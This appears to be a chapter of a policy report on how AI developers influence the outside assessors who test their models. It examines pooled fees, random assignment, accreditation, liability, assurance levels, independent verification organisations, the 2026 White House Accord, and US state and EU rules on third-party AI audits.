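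There are barriers besides money. The study also examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. For one of these tests, in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, covering risks that matter locally and that other testers might have missed. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. The records do not show Kenya running a model in any of the tests, but the same is true of Canada, a rich country. Either country may have preferred to let others run the models.

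Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could recognise a bad score in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring system. They were credited as co-authors of the report, but nothing in the public records gives Kenya the right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools, so it may be unable to check whether the next model helps with the same frauds.

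## Ways to take selection and payment out of the developer's hands

Researchers who work without an invitation are free of most of the developer's terms, but they lack the access a developer can grant and often have little money. Several proposals would provide both by having someone other than the developer choose testers, pay them or decide what they may see. No single proposal addresses all five means of influence, and several would create a new body with its own weaknesses.

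### Pooled fees and assigned assessors

With pooled fees, developers pay into a fund and a neutral body pays the assessors from it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the companies should bear the cost because they create the risk and profit from it. Drug companies likewise pay fees that fund the US regulator's review of their trials. If the fee is compulsory, a developer can't punish a harsh report by withholding money. But if the developer still decides which assessor gets the work, it keeps much of its influence over assessors.

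Voluntary funds offer weaker protection. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, through a trust that began with $130 million to cover six years. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back, but the board relies on Meta to keep adding to it.

Kalkar and colleagues prefer the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies and collects a compulsory fee. The precedent supports only part of their case, because the fee pays for this oversight and each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

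A single fund would also have great power over evaluators, because an evaluator that offended the fund might have no other source of work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public body approve the fund's budget and that a committee whose members serve fixed terms oversee its decisions.

When a lottery or a regulator assigns the assessor, the developer no longer chooses who evaluates it, and assessors have much less reason to be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Suppose two of six qualified assessors are lenient. A developer that chooses freely can hire a lenient one every time, while a random draw gives it a one in three chance of getting one. If it gets two of the strict assessors excluded by alleging conflicts of interest, that chance rises to one in two. Kalkar and colleagues would let developers object to an assessor only for a documented conflict or a gap in qualifications.

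A lottery may send a biologist to examine a company's network security, so Kalkar and colleagues would have the fund's administrator match assessors to the task and then use rotation or competitive selection among those who qualify. That should produce better matches, but companies and evaluators could lobby over the choice. Random assignment also does nothing about scope, access or publication, and the Gujarat trial can't show how well it would work on its own.

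### Accreditation, rotation and repeat checks

Accreditation stops a developer from hiring someone plainly unqualified, but the developer can still choose the most lenient qualified assessor. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated credit rating agencies. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The designation probably made matters worse in one respect, because investors relied on the ratings.

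An accreditor can also protect established firms from competition, or adopt the outlook of the industry it serves. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each accreditation to a defined kind of work, so an organisation accredited to assess AI tutors would need separate accreditation to assess hacking abilities. They would also bar assessors from selling repair advice to the companies they evaluate.

Fixed terms protect an assessor from dismissal after an unwelcome finding. Rotation limits how close the assessor and developer become, and an assessor that can't be reappointed has less reason to please the developer. But under both measures the developer may still make the first appointment, so it could choose a lenient assessor and keep it for the whole term.

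The length of an assessor's term matters because AI companies change their products quickly. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers. At that rate, a three-year term would cover about 18 releases. A one-year term would cover about six, and a new assessor might spend the first two releases learning how the company works. Rotation also requires enough competent organisations. If only two can do the job, each will return to the same developer after one term away and may be lenient because it expects to return.

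Repeat checks give assessors a reason to resist pressure from whoever chose or paid them. Suppose a supervisor re-examines one report in five and detects half of the softened reports in that sample. An assessor who softens one report has a 10% chance of being caught, so the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter them. The chance rises to 41% for an assessor who softens five reports. Repeat checks can also reveal unconscious bias.

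Kalkar and colleagues propose checks of random cases, high-stakes cases and credible complaints. An organisation with serious or repeated failings would get no new assignments and could lose its status. The checker would need the same version of the model and the same records as the first assessor, so the checks also depend on access. A checker who only reread the first assessor's files would also miss any document the developer had withheld from that assessor.

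### Liability and a right of access

If people harmed by a model could sue an assessor who had carelessly approved it, the assessor would have a strong reason to resist pressure from the developer, even though the developer would keep all of its powers. Liability could also drive assessors away. A small organisation that earns $200,000 for an assessment and faces a 1% chance of a $50 million judgment has an expected loss of $500,000, more than twice its fee. It might refuse the work, or word its conclusions so narrowly that nobody could rely on them.

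According to Kalkar and colleagues, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would give licensed assessors immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would encourage more organisations to do the work, but it would also protect careless ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving assessors legal protection only if they follow established best practice.

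Developers may also gain legal protection from a favourable report. Connecticut's pilot programme lets verified companies use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That rewards developers for seeking verification, but also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

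A statutory right of access would make assessors less dependent on the developer's goodwill and less afraid of losing the next invitation. The European Commission already has such a right over models on the EU market. Extending it to private assessors requires rules on who qualifies and what they may demand. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, researchers who want data from large online platforms must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform may propose an alternative.

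Disputes over what is necessary can use up the time for testing, so Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides. The law would also have to cover publication, since a right to see evidence doesn't include a right to publish it.

### Levels of assurance

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues combines several of these remedies. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They could choose their own measures and change the scope when they found something unexpected.

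Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the company as a whole.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
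| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Starting point for developers of advanced AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

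The levels measure confidence in the audit, so a company could undergo an AAL-2 audit and receive a damning result. Readers could quickly see from the level how far an auditor had relied on the company's word, as METR did in its 2025 pilot at Anthropic. But a company could also advertise that it had "achieved AAL-2", and customers might mistake the label for a safety rating.

An auditor's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, so approval of a safeguard would no longer count once the developer replaced it. Brundage and colleagues recommend regular deep reviews, additional reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

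To protect independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The proposal is less definite about payment, calling only for people to urgently explore alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It would also allow the public to receive redacted reports while boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the full text.

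Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might do the audits. These organizations would gain from greater demand, though the body the contributors propose could also punish them for poor work.

### When the evidence is insufficient

Kalkar and colleagues go further on payment and selection in their November 2026 paper on independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. They want IVOs to assess the businesses that use AI as well as the companies that build it. For example, an employer might need an assessment if it used a model to screen job applicants, but would not need one if it used the same model to draft emails.

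Under their design, lawmakers decide which uses require an assessment, and an oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs. An IVO bids for a job by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. The fund's administrator picks the winner and pays it as it completes agreed stages. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It may change its plan during the work if it records the reasons, and its report must separate the planned tests from later exploration.

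If the developer refuses to supply evidence and the arbitrator doesn't resolve the problem, the IVO may report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a valid finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information.

Suppose an IVO sets out to check ten safeguards, but the developer supplies records for only seven, and those seven safeguards work. A report of "no failures found" would be accurate but would reward the developer for withholding the other records. Under the proposed rule, the IVO would report that seven safeguards passed and that it could not assess the other three. A customer could then ask about those three or buy from a company whose safeguards all passed.

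The rule's effect would depend on how regulators and customers treated a finding of "insufficient evidence". If they treated it as a pass, developers would still gain by withholding unfavorable evidence. If they treated it as a failure, an IVO could damage a company by demanding records that were unnecessary or didn't exist. The arbitrator would have to decide which requests were reasonable.

The design protects publication less well than selection and payment. Companies could not suppress findings, but the full report would go only to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court where necessary. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO had assessed, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymous findings from many assessments. METR already publishes more than that in its reviews of Anthropic. The design might therefore remove a developer's influence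 over its assessor but leave the public knowing less about that developer.

Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary bodies don't yet exist or have no mandate for this work. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, and its compulsory fund would need legislation. Several of the authors work for evaluation organisations, which might benefit from the proposed, much larger market.

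### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use;
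- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising the industry's self-regulation. It mentions the possibility of future laws, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

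In December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They may therefore hire their auditors a month before settling the standards that the auditors will check. The auditors have no deadline, so a company could sign a contract in December, wait a year for a report and still keep its promise.

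The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it does not settle who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain customers from stricter qualifications, but the accord's text confirms her criticism.

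Signatories can supply their own definitions of independence, and the accord does not oblige them to adopt Anthropic's or the AI Evaluator Forum's. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. The Forum's condition about other significant business could exclude large consultancies that help customers install a developer's models.

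*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, one of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no settled system of funding. The investment could help relieve the shortage of evaluators, but it comes through a partnership with the company being assessed, not from a neutral fund. To judge Accenture's independence, readers would need to know how much money passes between the two companies and what other business they do together.

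### Duties to disclose and duties to be assessed

Some laws require developers to disclose whether outsiders assessed their models, while others require the assessment itself. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure. Large developers of advanced models must publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's text closely, takes a similar approach from January 2027.

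A disclosure duty leaves the developer with all five means of influence. But it lets customers and journalists see which companies avoid outside scrutiny, and it makes falsely claiming outside testing legally risky.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further, committing signatories to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. Signatories may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the developer conducts the search and could offer terms that few good evaluators would accept. Meta, which signed the White House accord, declined to sign the code in 2025.

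Illinois has gone furthest among the American states that Kalkar and colleagues surveyed. Its SB 315 requires large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit of catastrophic risks, starting in 2028.

| Instrument | Must an outsider assess the developer? | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, as a voluntary pledge | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators whom the developer appoints |
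| California's SB 53 | No, but the developer must disclose outsiders' part | Anyone the developer chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, but a similar disclosure duty starts in 2027 | Anyone the developer chooses |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | "Competent" auditors, "financially independent" of leading AI companies |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill | Yes, every six months | Organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce |

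Requiring companies to be assessed can create a market for lenient assessors if the companies still choose and pay them, as they did in Gujarat before the trial. Illinois guards against this by requiring auditors to be financially independent, but it names no body to license them. The requirement's effect will depend largely on whether an auditor whose income comes from several developers' fees counts as independent of each.

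California has begun to regulate assessors but does not yet require developers to hire them. SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and a companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's report that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Small organisations and academics could therefore take part without an accreditor's approval. The lack of a licence requirement would also remove a safeguard in the FRONTIER AI Act, because no official body would have to check an evaluator's competence or conflicts of interest beforehand.

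Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe this as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator might establish that a company's safeguards were poor but be unable to show that a catastrophe was imminent. If an evaluator reported insufficient evidence, the government would presumably have no grounds to block the model, so a developer would have less to fear from withholding records.

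Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said its wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the final version overrode Illinois's audit requirement, the federal law could leave some developers with fewer duties than they have now.

### Objections to compulsory assessment

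It seems possible to find enough people to audit the accord's six signatories, although a shortage of qualified people is a common objection. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about eleven weeks and dealt with one main question. If a full audit covered four subjects of that size and each signatory had two audits a year, the work would occupy about 29 people full time, with some extra work for repeat checks. Those people would need rare skills and no serious conflicts of interest. The shortage would be much worse if thousands of businesses that use AI needed assessments too, as Kalkar and colleagues envisage.

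Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues both warn that assessors under pressure to do more work could turn to checklists, and the methods are not yet good enough to rule this out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that specified today's tests in detail could soon require developers to pass tests that no longer revealed much.

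The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related problem with a proposed blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint lists obligations but does not state the prerequisites for its main requirements, including third-party audits. Lawmakers could phase in the duties, starting with questions that assessors can already answer.

The people who accredit assessors may also come under the industry's influence. Kalkar and colleagues point out that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with developers' staff and contractors. An accreditor that needs technical experts will probably recruit from the same group. Members from insurance, consumer groups and other safety-critical industries would bring different assumptions, though they would need time to learn the subject.

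Delay is a more serious problem for developers. Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That would take up almost half of a two-month gap between releases. Assessors could shorten the wait by starting on earlier versions and by reviewing what changes slowly, such as a company's procedures, separately from each model. Requiring a complete new audit before every minor update would probably do more harm than good.

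Security is the hardest objection to answer, because a developer that chooses its own testers can exclude people it doesn't trust with its secrets. If assessors were assigned and regularly rotated, more outsiders would see sensitive material, and the developer would have vetted none of them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body do the security checks and keep the most sensitive data in controlled environments. Assessors who mishandled it would lose their status and could face legal penalties. A developer could still report a specific security concern about a person, but the oversight body would decide whether to exclude them.
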